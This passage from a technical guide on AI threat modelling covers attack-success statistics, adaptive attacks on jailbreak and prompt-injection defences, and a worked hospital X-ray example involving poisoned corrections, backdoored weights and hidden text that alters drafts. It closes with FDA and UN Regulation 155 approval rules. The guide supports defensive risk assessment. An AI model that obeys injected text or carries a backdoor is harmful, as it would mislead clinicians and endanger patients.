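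Transferring a risk is legitimate only if the other party knows what risk it is accepting. The FDA's conditions are that the device maker has assessed all the relevant risks, including those from its suppliers, and has explained them to the user. The maker should also say what will happen when its support ends, and consider whether the user, who may be a patient, can manage the risk.

A risk should be accepted by someone who is accountable for the consequences and could pay for a fix. At Fabrikam, that is probably the head of sales. The engineer who built the report writer can explain the risk but shouldn't accept it on the company's behalf. Even a senior hospital manager who accepts a risk to patients doesn't bear that risk personally, which is one reason some approvals belong to regulators.

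The record should include the name of the person who accepted the risk, their reasons, and the conditions for reopening the decision. Breier and Hou suggest reopening it when the design changes, when a new kind of attacker comes into scope, or when someone publishes an attack on a part the product uses. An AI team should also reopen it when the model changes or the system gains a new tool.

### Linking each threat to a test

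A trace table shows what the team did about each threat and the evidence that it worked. The entries below are invented and assume that Fabrikam decided in advance to accept an attack success rate of at most 1% for misleading summaries.

| Threat | Control | Test and result | Residual risk | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A comment makes the model email the figures outside | Remove the email tool | Engineers look for any way to send mail from the model's account and find none | A reader could forward the report | Head of sales accepts |
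| A comment makes a bad quarter sound good | Filter out comments that look like instructions | 6 of 300 different hostile comments succeed | The true rate could be about 4% | Rejected; a manager will read each report, then the team will retest |
| A salesperson submits false figures | Managers check a sample | No test yet | Same as before the control | Open |

The last row follows a rule that Breier and Hou propose for car hardware, under which a control doesn't count in the rating until the evidence for it exists. They don't count a description of the design as evidence, because it shows that a protection exists but not how strong it is. Without this rule, a team could lower a score just by planning a control.

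A reviewer can use the table to find threats that have no control and controls that don't address any threat. Both need an explanation, though the unmatched controls may be left over from an earlier design. The table should also record which model version and settings the team tested.

### Why tests of AI controls produce rates

An attack on a language model may fail once and succeed a minute later with the same text. One test therefore shows less than it would for an ordinary access check, which normally gives the same answer to the same request. In *Technical Blog*, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) describes five attacks on an agent built on a 2024 model. Their average success rate was 57% when the testers tried each attack once and 80% when they tried each 25 times. Results of such tests therefore need to be reported as rates, with a sample size and a confidence bound.

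Suppose a control never fails in *n* independent trials. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives the upper bound at 95% confidence:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*.

If 300 trials produce no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 1%. If the true rate were higher, 300 trials without a failure would happen less than 5% of the time. A single failure in 300 raises the bound to about 1.6%. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials with no failures.

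Even a 1% attack success rate can be too high when attempts take little effort. An attacker with an independent 1% chance each time has a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts. Testers should therefore report whether the success rate is per attempt or per attacker, and how many attempts the attacker had.

The trials also have to be independent, and running ten prompts 30 times each doesn't provide 300 independent trials. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz ran 50 prompts three times each and found that 15% of attacks succeeded after the controls. If all 150 runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be about 10% to 22%. If the three runs of each prompt always agreed, there would effectively be only 50 trials, and the interval would be about 8% to 27%. Test records should give counts as well as percentages. The study reports 15% for one category with 30 runs, which would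 mean 4.5 successful attacks.

The same problem affects Anthropic's test with 40 scenarios. An attacker who made 200 attempts in each and never succeeded would have failed 8,000 times. But if the team wants to estimate the share of new scenarios that would be vulnerable, it has only 40 trials, so the upper bound on that share is about 7%.

An average success rate can also hide the most important attack. CAISI's five attacks ranged from sending a harmless email to running a malicious program, and their success rates differed widely. Running the malicious program was among the more successful attacks and one of the most damaging. The team should measure a separate success rate and set a separate acceptance limit for each serious threat.

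### Testing against attackers who adapt

A confidence bound applies only to attacks like those tested. The web-browsing tests described earlier showed that success rates can rise sharply once attackers revise their attempts.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) examined 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. In the original tests, attack success rates were near zero for most of them. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power to find out whether a defence could be broken at all, so these rates don't show what a casual attacker would achieve.

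Later work found a smaller but still large gap. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested several defences on a small model and recorded the success rate of the most successful attack on each. These rates averaged 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. Part of that increase may come from the choice of test cases, because they ran the fixed attacks on 420 cases and the adaptive ones on 40 cases selected as vulnerable.

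Newer models resist fixed attacks much better, so a fixed test is even less informative. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports that fixed methods of disguising a harmful request hardly work any more on three recent Anthropic models, and that most of the remaining successes come from adaptive attacks. Anthropic's own results for Fable 5.1 are similar. On a benchmark of known injections, attackers succeeded 1.0% of the time within 15 attempts. Without the extra detectors, the automated attacker succeeded at least once in 31 of the 40 coding scenarios. The two tests used different scenarios and numbers of attempts, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of adaptation alone.

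Anthropic argues that the coding test was harsher than real life because the attacker had trained on the same scenarios, while a real attacker usually doesn't know the target's set-up and risks detection with each attempt. That is reasonable, but the test attacker had trained against earlier Claude models, and one trained against Fable 5.1 itself might have done better.

Test results also depend on where a team gets its attacks. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that, in the public prompt-injection competition described earlier, attacks that worked on the more robust models often worked on the weaker ones too, but attacks that worked on the weaker models did not often work on the more robust ones. Testing a strong model with attacks collected from weaker ones will therefore make it look safer than it is.

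Adaptive tests need a different kind of result, because the formula for a clean run assumes independent trials, and an adaptive attacker builds new attempts on what it learned from old ones. For the output filter that leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks, the formula would give an upper bound of 0.02% on the leak rate, but a cleverer attacker might have found a way through. It is more accurate to report what the attacker knew, how many attempts and how much computing time it had, and whether it was still making progress when the test ended. The acceptance criteria can set those conditions in advance, so that a team doesn't stop attacking its own system as soon as it gets a result it likes.

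## A worked example from system diagram to approval decision

The example is an imaginary hospital tool that ranks chest X-rays by urgency and drafts reports on them. The probabilities, ratings, test results and acceptance limits are invented, but figures attributed to named studies are real. The hospital's staff built the tool for their own radiology department, so the medical director decides whether to deploy it. Any regulatory approval required by law would be a separate step.

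A ranking model reads each new scan and moves urgent ones, such as those that seem to show a collapsed lung, to the front of the radiologists' worklist. A language model that can also read images drafts a report from the scan and the referring doctor's request. The team downloaded the starting weights for both models from a public website. Radiologists correct the tool's mistakes, and each quarter the team retrains the ranking model on their corrections.

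Before anyone rates a threat, the medical director sets four acceptance criteria:

1. Even if an attacker is already on the hospital's network, the chance that an attack makes the tool rank an urgent scan as routine is at most 10% a year.
2. If any scan waits two hours unread, an alarm reaches the on-call radiologist.
3. Hostile text changes a finding in at most 1% of test drafts.
4. If the tool fails, the worklist returns to arrival order within ten minutes.

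The first limit would be too high without the second, which restricts how long a wrongly ranked scan can wait.

### The diagram and the assets

In the diagram, square brackets mark outside parties, round brackets programs, and equals signs data stores. A letter between bars is a trust boundary.

```
SCANS     [X-ray machine] -> =image archive= -|A|-> (ranking program)
          (ranking program) -> =worklist= -|A|-> [radiologist]

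DRAFTS    =image archive= -|A|-> (drafting program)
          [referring doctor] -|A|-> (drafting program)
          (drafting program) -> =drafts= -|A|-> [radiologist]

LEARNING  [radiologist] -|A|-> =corrections= -|B|-> (retraining)
          (retraining) <-> =model registry= -|B|-> (ranking program)

WEIGHTS   [public website] -|C|-> =model registry=
          =model registry= -|B|-> (drafting program)

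CONTROL   [administrator] -|D|-> every program and store except the archive
          every program -> =logs=
```

Boundary A separates the tool from the rest of the hospital's network, B separates the running tool from the training area, C is the boundary with the internet, and D encloses the administrator's privileges. The diagram has no arrow from the drafting program to the worklist, so text hidden in a doctor's request could corrupt a draft but not change the order of the scans.

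Boundary A matters because DICOM, the standard format and protocol for medical images, offers little protection by default. For *Is That Really My X-Ray?* (2026), Yaben, Elzer and colleagues searched the internet and found 3,979 DICOM systems that accepted unencrypted connections without a login. They did not try to read or change any images, but DICOM has a command for storing new ones. They also installed six DICOM products, and none required a login.

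| Asset | What an attacker could do with it |
|---|---|
| Scans | Hide or invent a finding |
| Doctors' requests | Add text that the language model follows |
| Ranking model's weights | Change the ranking of every scan |
| Language model's weights | Change every draft |
| Corrections | Poison the next ranking model |
| Worklist | Delay an urgent scan directly |
| Drafts | Mislead a radiologist or learn a diagnosis |
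| Fixed test scans | Hide a fall in accuracy |
| Administrator's credentials | Change anything on the tool's servers |
| Logs | Conceal an attack |

### Threats, controls and tests

One of the experts who reviewed Jaal and Bahsi's list of healthcare threats wanted to see the impact of each threat. The table below includes an impact score from 1 to 5 and a separate rating for how easy the attack would be before any controls.

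| Threat | Ease | Impact | Control | Test and result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An intruder alters a scan on its way to the tool | High | 5 | X-ray machines sign scans; any scan that fails the check goes straight to a radiologist | Testers send 300 altered or repeated scans; all fail the check |
| Someone submits false corrections | Medium | 5 | A second radiologist checks each change from urgent to routine; the team compares new and old models | Testers poison 20 practice retrainings; the team catches all 20 |
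| The downloaded weights contain a backdoor | Low | 5 | The team checks the file's fingerprint, a code calculated from its contents | The fingerprint matches, but no test rules out an unknown trigger |
| A thief uses the administrator's account | High | 5 | None yet | None |
| Hidden text changes a draft | High | 4 | A radiologist signs every report | 24 of 300 hostile texts change a finding |
| The tool leaks patient data | Medium | 4 | A firewall blocks outgoing connections | Every program tries to reach the internet and fails |
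| A flood of requests stops the tool | Medium | 3 | The worklist returns to arrival order | This takes six minutes in a drill |
| An intruder deletes the logs | Medium | 3 | A separate server keeps a copy | The tool's administrator tries to delete the copy and fails |

The FDA tells device makers to assume an attacker can alter, drop and replay network data, so the testers replay old scans as well as altering new ones. Last year's scan of a patient's healthy lungs would still have a valid signature, so the signature has to cover the date and the patient's identity. Signatures don't help with dropped scans, so the worklist needs to flag any X-ray that was taken but never arrived.

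A signature also does not help if someone alters the scan inside the X-ray machine before the machine signs it. The team therefore has to test the ranking model on altered scans too, including some with realistic edits. *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (2026) warns that a model may resist obvious pixel changes and still be vulnerable to realistic edits.

Radiologists can't be relied on to spot such edits. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*, asked four radiologists to pick out artificial X-rays from a mixture of real and artificial ones. They recognised only 34% of the artificial X-rays that the image generator had made by modifying a real one. The generator had added disease to normal X-rays, whereas this attacker would want to hide it, so the figure is only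 a rough guide.

False corrections could go unnoticed for longer. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) points out that hospital staff could, during routine work, add the few hundred poisoned samples an attack may need. It estimates that detection commonly takes 6 to 12 months, during which this hospital would retrain its model two to four times. It suggests that radiologists review cases where the current model disagrees with the previous two, though nobody has validated this for healthcare. With quarterly retraining, those three versions span only six months, so all three could be poisoned. The hospital therefore also compares each new model with the one it had before the first retraining.

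The firewall tests follow a real deployment at University Hospital Bonn. *Secure On-Premise Deployment of Open-Weights Large Language Models in Radiology* (Nowak, Laß and colleagues, 2026) describes automated tests that the system can't reach the internet and that it shuts down if a forbidden connection becomes possible. This isolation can stop a tampered model from sending out patient data, but a tampered ranking model can still misrank a scan without a connection.

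The drafting program fails its test because hostile text changed 8% of drafts and the limit is 1%. Published results also give reason for caution. In *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026) tested four models on surgical videos and found that misleading text in the prompt cut the most accurate model's score from 80% to 45%. *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* reports that all four models tested were vulnerable to instructions hidden in medical images, where people would not readily notice them. Both studies used models that are now old, so the hospital's own test is better evidence about the drafting program.

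### The attack tree

The goal at the top of the tree is to make the tool rank an urgent scan as routine at least once in a year. Arrows show how the controls change the estimates.

```
GOAL: the tool ranks an urgent scan as routine (OR)
|
+-- Altered scan (AND)
|     +-- an intruder gets onto the network     0.25
|     +-- the intruder alters a scan            0.20 -> 0.04
|
+-- Poisoned corrections                        0.03 -> 0.01
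|
+-- Tampered weights                            0.02
```

Before the controls, the altered-scan route has a chance of 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.05. If the three routes are independent, the total is

1 − (0.95 × 0.97 × 0.98) = 0.097, or 9.7%.

With the controls, the first route falls to 0.25 × 0.04 = 0.01, and the total is

1 − (0.99 × 0.99 × 0.98) = 0.040, or 4.0%.

These reductions need evidence. Cutting 0.03 to 0.01 assumes that the checks on corrections stop two out of three attacks that would otherwise succeed. The team caught all 20 practice attacks, so the 95% upper bound on its miss rate for similar attacks is about 14%, well below the one in three assumed. For altered scans, the remaining 0.04 is mostly a guess about attackers who get into the X-ray machine itself, a case the 300 test scans did not cover.

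The estimate for tampered weights stays at 0.02 because a matching fingerprint shows only that the hospital has the file listed on the website. This route now accounts for about half the total. Even perfect protection against altered scans would lower the total only from 4.0% to 3.0%.

The tree also treats all three routes as equally harmful. An intruder might alter one patient's scan, but a model with bad weights could misrank every similar scan until somebody notices. The FDA asks device makers to consider separately any attacks that could harm many patients, and on that basis the weights deserve more attention than their 2% alone would justify.

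### Changing the assumptions

The totals depend heavily on the assumptions that an intruder has only a 25% chance of getting onto the network and that nobody can bypass all the controls at once.

| Assumption | Before controls | After controls |
|---|---|---|
| Original estimates | 9.7% | 4.0% |
| Hostile network (0.25 becomes 1) | 24.0% | 6.9% |
| Original network, plus theft of the administrator's account (0.05) | 14.2% | 8.8% |
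| Both changes | 27.8% | 11.5% |

The 0.25 was a guess about attackers and the hospital's other defences, so the tool's developers can't do much to make it true. Signing the scans makes the guess matter less. Without the controls, a wrong guess adds 14.3 percentage points to the total, but with them it adds only 2.9. A control can therefore be worth more than it appears under the original estimates.

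A yearly chance of a break-in also leaves out intruders already inside. Rahi, Siddika and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Healthcare Cyber Threats*, calculated that five long-running attack campaigns lasted 517 days on average. This is a good reason to base the first acceptance criterion on the assumption that the network is hostile.

The administrator's account reveals a different problem. The controls look separate in the table, but one person can switch off the signature check, approve a poisoned model or rearrange the worklist. If a thief has a 5% chance of stealing the account and then causes the event, the controlled total is

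1 − (0.95 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.98) = 0.088, or 8.8%.

The right comparison for this figure is 14.2%, because the account existed before the controls did. Comparing it with the original 9.7% would wrongly suggest that the controls achieved almost nothing. The controls still help, but adding more of the same kind would do little about the largest remaining route.

Rahi and colleagues found that 12 of the 44 attacker groups, malware families and campaigns they studied used valid accounts. That makes account theft a realistic threat, but this hospital can't judge from that count whether 5% is the right estimate.

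With both changes, the total is 11.5%, which is over the 10% limit. To meet it, the hospital has to cut the chance of the account attack from 5% to about 3.3%. The medical director therefore needs only good evidence that a new control would stop at least a third of these attacks, not a precise estimate.

One option is to require two administrators to approve every important change. If thefts of their accounts were independent, the chance of both being stolen would be 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, and the total on a hostile network would fall to 7.1%. If a single fraudulent email could deceive both administrators, the total could stay at 11.5%. The two administrators should therefore work in different teams and log in with separate physical keys.

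### Ranking by exploitability alone

The team now ranks the same routes by their ISO/SAE 21434 points, where fewer points mean an easier attack. For an intruder already on the network, altering an unsigned scan gets 5 points: 1 for a week's work, 3 for proficient skills and 1 for easy access. Public knowledge and standard equipment add none.

| Route | Before controls | After controls | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
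| Alter a scan | 5 (high) | 17 (medium) | The attacker now has to get into the X-ray machine |
| Steal the administrator's account | 8 (high) | 8 (high) | No control yet |
| Poison the corrections | 14 (medium) | 21 (low) | The attacker now has to get past a second radiologist and the model comparison |
| Tamper with the weights | 20 (low) | 20 (low) | The fingerprint doesn't make tampering at the source harder |

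With the controls in place, tampered weights (2%) rank above altered scans (1%) by the original probabilities, but below them by exploitability. The rankings differ because the original probabilities include the 0.25 chance of an intruder on the network, while exploitability is rated as if the intruder is already there. If the probabilities are also calculated for a hostile network, both methods give the same order: the administrator's account, altered scans, tampered weights and poisoned corrections.

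Exploitability doesn't give a total to compare with the 10% limit. But a hospital that refused to use the tool while any easy attack with an impact of 5 remained possible would also have to protect the administrator's account first.

### Ordinary mistakes and the benefit to patients

The tree leaves out the model's own mistakes, which are a much more common cause of wrong rankings. Baltruschat, Steinmeister and colleagues (2020), in *Smart chest X-ray worklist prioritization using artificial intelligence*, simulated a ranking tool with data from a hospital in Hamburg. About 3.8% of the hospital's chest X-rays showed a collapsed lung, and the model missed 18% of these at the setting that gave the shortest average wait. At those rates, a hospital that takes 10,000 chest X-rays a year would have about 68 such misses.

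In the simulation, ranking cut the average time to a report on a collapsed lung from 80 to 36 minutes, but the longest wait rose from 890 to 1,178 minutes because missed cases went to the back of the queue. Moving any scan to the front after a maximum wait cut the longest wait to 979 minutes and raised the average only to 39. That is still longer than the 890 minutes when scans were read in order of arrival, so this hospital's alarm calls a radiologist as well as moving the scan. The alarm went off for all 100 scans that testers deliberately misranked. It works whether the cause is an attack or a mistake, so it may protect more patients than any control in the threat table.

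The benefit also depends on which patients the tool is for. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 93,326 X-rays requested by UK primary care services. Ranking by AI cut the median time to a report from 47 to 34 hours, but patients did not get CT scans or lung cancer diagnoses significantly sooner. For these patients, the trial gives the hospital little reason to accept the added risk. The case for using the tool on emergency and inpatient scans is better but rests on a simulation, so the hospital should measure the benefit itself.

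### The decision record

The medical director considers ranking and drafting separately, since one may be acceptable without the other. Other people in the hospital may also attach conditions. In Bonn, the data protection officer limited the storage of chats to 30 days, and the works council, which represents employees, agreed only if nobody collected usage statistics to monitor staff. The works council's condition could conflict with a control in this example, because investigating false corrections requires a record of who made each one. The decision therefore restricts how the hospital may use that record.

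| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Chest X-ray tool, with the model versions and settings that the team tested |
| Ranking | **Approve with conditions**, for emergency and inpatient scans only |
| Drafting | **Refuse** |
| Reasons for the ranking decision | Likely to speed up urgent reports. The yearly chance of a successful attack is 11.5%, above the 10% limit, but should fall to about 7% if two-person approval works. The delay alarm passed its test. |
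| Reasons for the drafting decision | Hostile text changed 8% of drafts, against a limit of 1%. |
| Conditions before use | Testers confirm that one stolen administrator account can't change the models, controls or worklist. The team disconnects the drafting program. |
| Conditions during use | The team keeps at least a year of old models, as well as the original. Staff use the record of who made each correction only to investigate security problems. Radiology reports waiting times and missed urgent scans every month. |
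| Decided by | Medical director; approval ends after 12 months |

| Residual risk | Owner |
|---|---|
| Someone alters a scan before the X-ray machine signs it | Head of medical engineering |
| False corrections get past both checks | Head of radiology |
| The downloaded weights contain an undiscovered backdoor | Medical director |
| A thief gets both administrators' accounts | Head of IT security |
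| The model misses an urgent scan without any attack | Head of radiology |
| Patient data leaks despite the firewall | Head of IT security |
| The tool stops, or someone tampers with its logs | Head of IT security |

A quarterly retraining doesn't reopen the decision if the new model passes the same tests. Any of these events does:

- A retrained model fails a test, or the team replaces the downloaded weights.
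- An intruder gets into an X-ray machine, or steals a radiologist's or administrator's account.
- Someone publishes a practical attack on the models or on the hospital's DICOM software.
- The delay alarm fails, or urgent scans wait longer than they did in arrival order.
- The hospital wants to rank scans from primary care or to reconnect the drafting program.

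## Approval of medical devices and vehicles

The medical director in the X-ray example was deciding only whether the hospital would use its own tool. A company that wanted to sell the same tool in the United States would normally need permission from the FDA, whose reviewers would judge the tool's security mainly from documents. Carmakers face a similar review in the European Union and other places that apply UN Regulation 155. The FDA lets device makers choose how to look for threats, while Regulation 155 includes a list of threats that every carmaker must consider.

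### What US law requires

The legal duties are in section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Ensuring cybersecurity of devices*. They cover any "cyber device", meaning one that contains software, can connect to the internet, and has features that could be vulnerable to cybersecurity threats. Anyone who has applied to sell such a device since 29 March 2023 has had to:

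- submit a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after sale, including how the maker will handle reports from outsiders
- maintain processes that give "reasonable assurance" that the device and related systems are secure
- release patches on a regular schedule, and as soon as possible for critical vulnerabilities that could cause uncontrolled risks
- provide a software bill of materials, which lists the device's software components, including commercial and open-source ones

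The FDA interprets "can connect to the internet" broadly. A device with a USB port qualifies, even if only a service technician uses the port and the maker never meant the device to go online. The X-ray tool would count even if a firewall blocked its outgoing connections.

Section 524B doesn't mention threat models. The FDA makes recommendations about them in its guidance of 3 February 2026, which isn't binding. A maker may use another approach that satisfies the law, but it still has to convince the FDA. The agency considers security when deciding whether a device is safe and effective, so it can reject a device on security grounds.

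Many devices reach the US market because the maker shows that they are "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. The guidance gives the example of a company applying to sell alarm software for a central nursing station. The software lacks the encryption needed against a recently discovered threat. The FDA may ask for more evidence, and if that evidence is inadequate, it would probably find that the software is not equivalent, since nurses rely on accurate alarms to monitor patients. A maker therefore can't assume that an older product's protections will be enough for a new one.

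### What the FDA wants in a threat model

The threat model should cover the whole "medical device system", which includes the hospital networks, other devices and update servers that the device connects to. A diagram of the X-ray tool would need to show its two models, the X-ray machines, the image archive, the radiologists' worklist and the servers that send out the company's new weights.

Makers should state their assumptions about the system and its surroundings. The hostile hospital network in the worked example comes from the FDA. The agency accepts that a maker can't foresee every hospital, and advises designing for the worst case, such as the least secure network the maker expects. A maker therefore shouldn't assume that the hospital's firewall will protect the device. Designing for the worst case matters more for a commercial product than for a hospital's own tool, because the company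 can't inspect every customer's network.

The threat model should also cover risks from suppliers, manufacturing, installation, maintenance and decommissioning, which a traditional safety assessment might overlook. For the X-ray tool, someone might tamper with the weights before installation, or infect a laptop that a technician later connects to the tool. A hospital might also sell an old server with scans and weights still on its disk. The buyer could study the weights to attack hospitals that still use the same model. Makers should therefore tell customers how to erase a device before disposing of it.

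A maker may use any threat-modelling method or combination of methods, but should explain the choice. For example, a maker could explain that it used STRIDE for the network and Mauri and Damiani's method for the training data, because the product retrains on radiologists' corrections. This would be more useful to a reviewer than the explanation that STRIDE is widely accepted, because the reviewer could check whether either method had missed an important part of the system.

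The results of the threat model should go into a security risk assessment, which the FDA wants makers to keep separate from the safety risk assessment. One reason is that the FDA rejects probability estimates for security incidents. Another is that an attacker can turn a rare fault into a common one. In the FDA's example, a maker accepts the risk of a software fault because a clinician triggers it only occasionally, but an attacker who finds the fault could trigger it continuously. Similarly, a machine-learning model that misreads one scan in 10,000 may be safe enough in ordinary use, but that rate is a poor guide to the risk if someone can deliberately produce the scans it misreads.

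The amount of documentation depends on the security risk, which can differ from the risk of ordinary software failure. An unconnected thermometer needs very little, but the same thermometer needs much more if it is on a network or if another device uses its readings to control treatment.

### Diagrams, traceability and tests

The FDA recommends at least four "views" of the system, each with diagrams and an explanation. Manufacturers don't have to repeat a view that the threat model already covers.

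| View | What it shows | Example for the X-ray tool |
|---|---|---|
| Global system | The device and all its connections | The route from X-ray machine to radiologist, and the company's update servers |
| Multi-patient harm | Defences against attacks that could harm many patients | Protection against tampered weights that misrank scans at every hospital |
| Updates and patches | The full route of an update, including parts the maker doesn't control | New weights travelling from the company's training servers to each hospital |
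| Security use cases | Each function where a breach could make the device unsafe or ineffective | Ranking scans, accepting corrections and raising the delay alarm |

A reviewer should be able to trace a threat through the risk assessment and software list to a test. This is easy for the X-ray tool's altered scans, but a reviewer can trace a backdoor in the downloaded weights only as far as the fingerprint check. Traceability lets someone who didn't build the tool see this gap, although it doesn't solve the problem.

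Makers should also submit the results of penetration tests, in which testers try to break into the product. The report should cover the testers' expertise and independence from the developers, what they tested, how long they spent and what they found. If the maker hired outside testers, the FDA wants their original report. The maker should explain any problem it has left unfixed. If it plans to fix the problem in a later release, it should say when that release is due and how long it will take to reach devices in use.

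Most of the recommended tests are designed to find flaws in ordinary software. They include fuzz testing (feeding a program large numbers of malformed inputs) and searching the code for built-in passwords. A product could pass both while its model contained a backdoor. The section on testing doesn't describe attacks on a model, so anyone preparing an application for an AI device will have to add tests for them. Evasion tests could be included under "abuse or misuse cases".

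### Advice on threats to AI devices

The FDA gives more specific advice in its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices. It lists seven risks that an attacker could cause or make worse:

- data poisoning
- model inversion or stealing
- evasion
- leakage of training data or of data from the model's use
- overfitting, where a model fits its training examples too closely and copes badly with new ones
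- bias
- performance drift, where a model's accuracy changes over time

The last three often happen without an attacker. Including them on a security list is still useful, because a company that sees accuracy fall may assume that the patients or equipment have changed and never check for tampering. The list omits prompt injection, so it is a weak guide for programs like the X-ray tool's drafting program.

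Other parts of the draft mostly concern accuracy but are also useful for threat modelling. Under the draft, a company that starts from a pre-trained model should say how it got the model and what data the model was trained on. The X-ray tool's starting weights came from a public website, so its maker might not know what data was used to train them. Companies should also describe how they keep test data away from the people developing the model. A threat modeller can use that description to see who could alter the test cases to hide a fall in accuracy.

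The draft also describes plans for monitoring a device after sale, including checks for missing values and duplicate records in its input. These checks could reveal some attacks as well as accidents. But for devices that reach the market through substantial equivalence, the FDA generally doesn't require a monitoring plan.

The draft is marked "Not for Implementation", and the FDA has been slow to finish it. The agency put the final version on its lower-priority "B-list" for fiscal 2026, but Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that it is now among the top priorities for fiscal 2027, which ends in September 2027. The FDA also plans to draft guidance on generative AI, after publishing a discussion paper on generative AI devices in August and asking for comments (FDA, 2026).

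Makers can also use AAMI CR515:2025, a document on AI security from the Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation, a standards body. The FDA recognised it in February 2026, which lets makers cite it in applications. Using it isn't compulsory, and citing it doesn't prove that a particular device is secure.

### How Regulation 155 works

The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) sets the rules for vehicles in *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025). The regulation covers cars, lorries, trailers and motorcycles that have at least one electronic control unit, a small computer that runs part of the vehicle. A national approval authority decides on approval, often with help from a testing organisation called a technical service.

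The process has five main steps:

1. The carmaker shows that it has processes for managing security from development until the last vehicle of a type goes out of use. The authority then gives it a certificate that lasts up to three years.
2. For each type of vehicle, the carmaker carries out an "exhaustive risk assessment". It has to consider the vehicle's separate parts, how they interact, and how they interact with outside systems.
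3. The carmaker adds controls for the risks it found and tests them.
4. The authority checks the documents and tests a vehicle.
5. The authority approves or refuses the vehicle type.

An exhaustive assessment is impossible because nobody can list every possible threat. Paragraph 7.3.3 of the regulation makes the duty easier to enforce by requiring the carmaker to consider every threat listed in Part A of Annex 5, "as well as any other relevant risk". Parts B and C list controls, and the carmaker must use those that are relevant to its risks, or find others if they aren't enough.

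Paragraph 5.1.3 requires the authority to refuse approval if the carmaker didn't consider all the listed threats, didn't protect the vehicle against the risks it identified, or didn't test its security measures properly. It must also refuse if it doesn't have enough information to judge the vehicle's security. A carmaker can't avoid refusal by claiming that the details are trade secrets, although the authority has to keep them confidential.

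Under paragraph 5.1.2, the authority or technical service tests a sample of the security measures, alone or with the carmaker. The FDA's guidance relies instead on test reports that the applicant submits.

The authority's sampling is weak because it concentrates on risks that the carmaker rated high, and those ratings can be badly wrong, as the simulated lane-drift attacks showed. A carmaker that had considered only the attack requiring confidential design data might have rated the risk too low for the authority to test it. The regulation doesn't limit testing to high risks, so a careful authority should also test some that the carmaker rated low.

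### What the vehicle threat list leaves out

Part A of Annex 5 gives 67 examples under 30 headings. They include false messages from other vehicles, tampered software updates, falsified mileage and infected USB sticks. An analyst should read all three parts of the annex, because Part C has controls for the physical loss of data, a threat that Part A does not list.

As amended up to January 2025, the list doesn't mention training data, machine-learning models or inputs designed to fool a model. Some existing entries come close:

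| Attack | Closest entry in Annex 5 | What the entry misses |
|---|---|---|
| Stickers make a model misread a road sign | Manipulating what a sensor measures (32.1) | The camera works correctly, and the mistake happens in the model |
| Someone poisons the training data | Hardware or software "engineered to enable an attack" (27.1) | The poisoned material is data, and the carmaker may have collected it |
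| A supplier's model contains a backdoor | The same entry (27.1) | The listed control is good development practice, which may not reveal a backdoor in the weights |
| Someone copies a model through its answers | Extraction of proprietary software (19.1) | The attacker doesn't need the model's files |
| Hidden text gives instructions to a car's language model | Information from an untrusted source (6.1) | The listed control checks that a message is authentic, but an authentic message can still contain a hostile instruction |

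A listed threat can closely resemble the sticker attack and still have a control that doesn't stop it. Entry 32.1 gives the example of a magnet that interferes with a gearbox sensor, and the listed control is to prevent and detect unauthorised access. That won't stop someone from putting stickers on a public sign. Comparing data from several sources, a control listed for a different threat, would be more useful. If the camera reads a speed limit of 80 and the map has 30, the car can at least treat the camera's reading as doubtful.

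Carmakers must consider any relevant risk, even if it isn't on the list, so they can't ignore these attacks. But the authority's position is weaker for an unlisted threat, because it first has to argue that the threat was relevant, while for a listed one it only has to check whether the carmaker considered it. A carmaker that uses machine learning should therefore add its own rows for these attacks, and an authority should ask to see them.

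The UN's rules on automated driving don't necessarily fill this gap. Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, requires that cyberattacks not make the system less effective, and carmakers demonstrate this by complying with Regulation 155. Anything an assessment under Regulation 155 misses can therefore be missed for the automated system too.

### A free choice of method or a fixed list

Neither Regulation 155 nor the FDA requires carmakers or device makers to use a particular threat-modelling method. Regulation 155 sets a minimum list of threats, and mentions ISO/SAE 21434 only as an example of what the authority's staff should know about. The FDA recommends a minimum set of documents and describes in detail the diagrams, assessments and test reports it wants.

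The best argument for the FDA's approach is that medical devices vary widely. A single list of attacks that suited both a thermometer and a surgical robot would be either very long or very vague. Makers can also respond to a new kind of attack without waiting for a regulator to add it to a list. And a company that has to justify its own method may think harder about its product than one that fills in a prescribed table.

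Letting companies choose their own threat-modelling method only works if reviewers can notice what an analysis is missing. Two companies may analyse similar products in ways that are hard to compare, and a company may choose a method that overlooks its product's worst problem. STRIDE, for instance, can miss evasion attacks unless the analysts already know about them, and a reviewer who doesn't know about them either may accept the result.

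A fixed list protects against this kind of shared ignorance. It also makes decisions more consistent, which matters for vehicles because countries that apply the regulation generally accept one another's approvals. Without common standards, a carmaker could apply to the most lenient authority. To help prevent this, UNECE also requires each authority to share its assessment methods and criteria with the others before granting its first approval. The others then have 14 days to comment.

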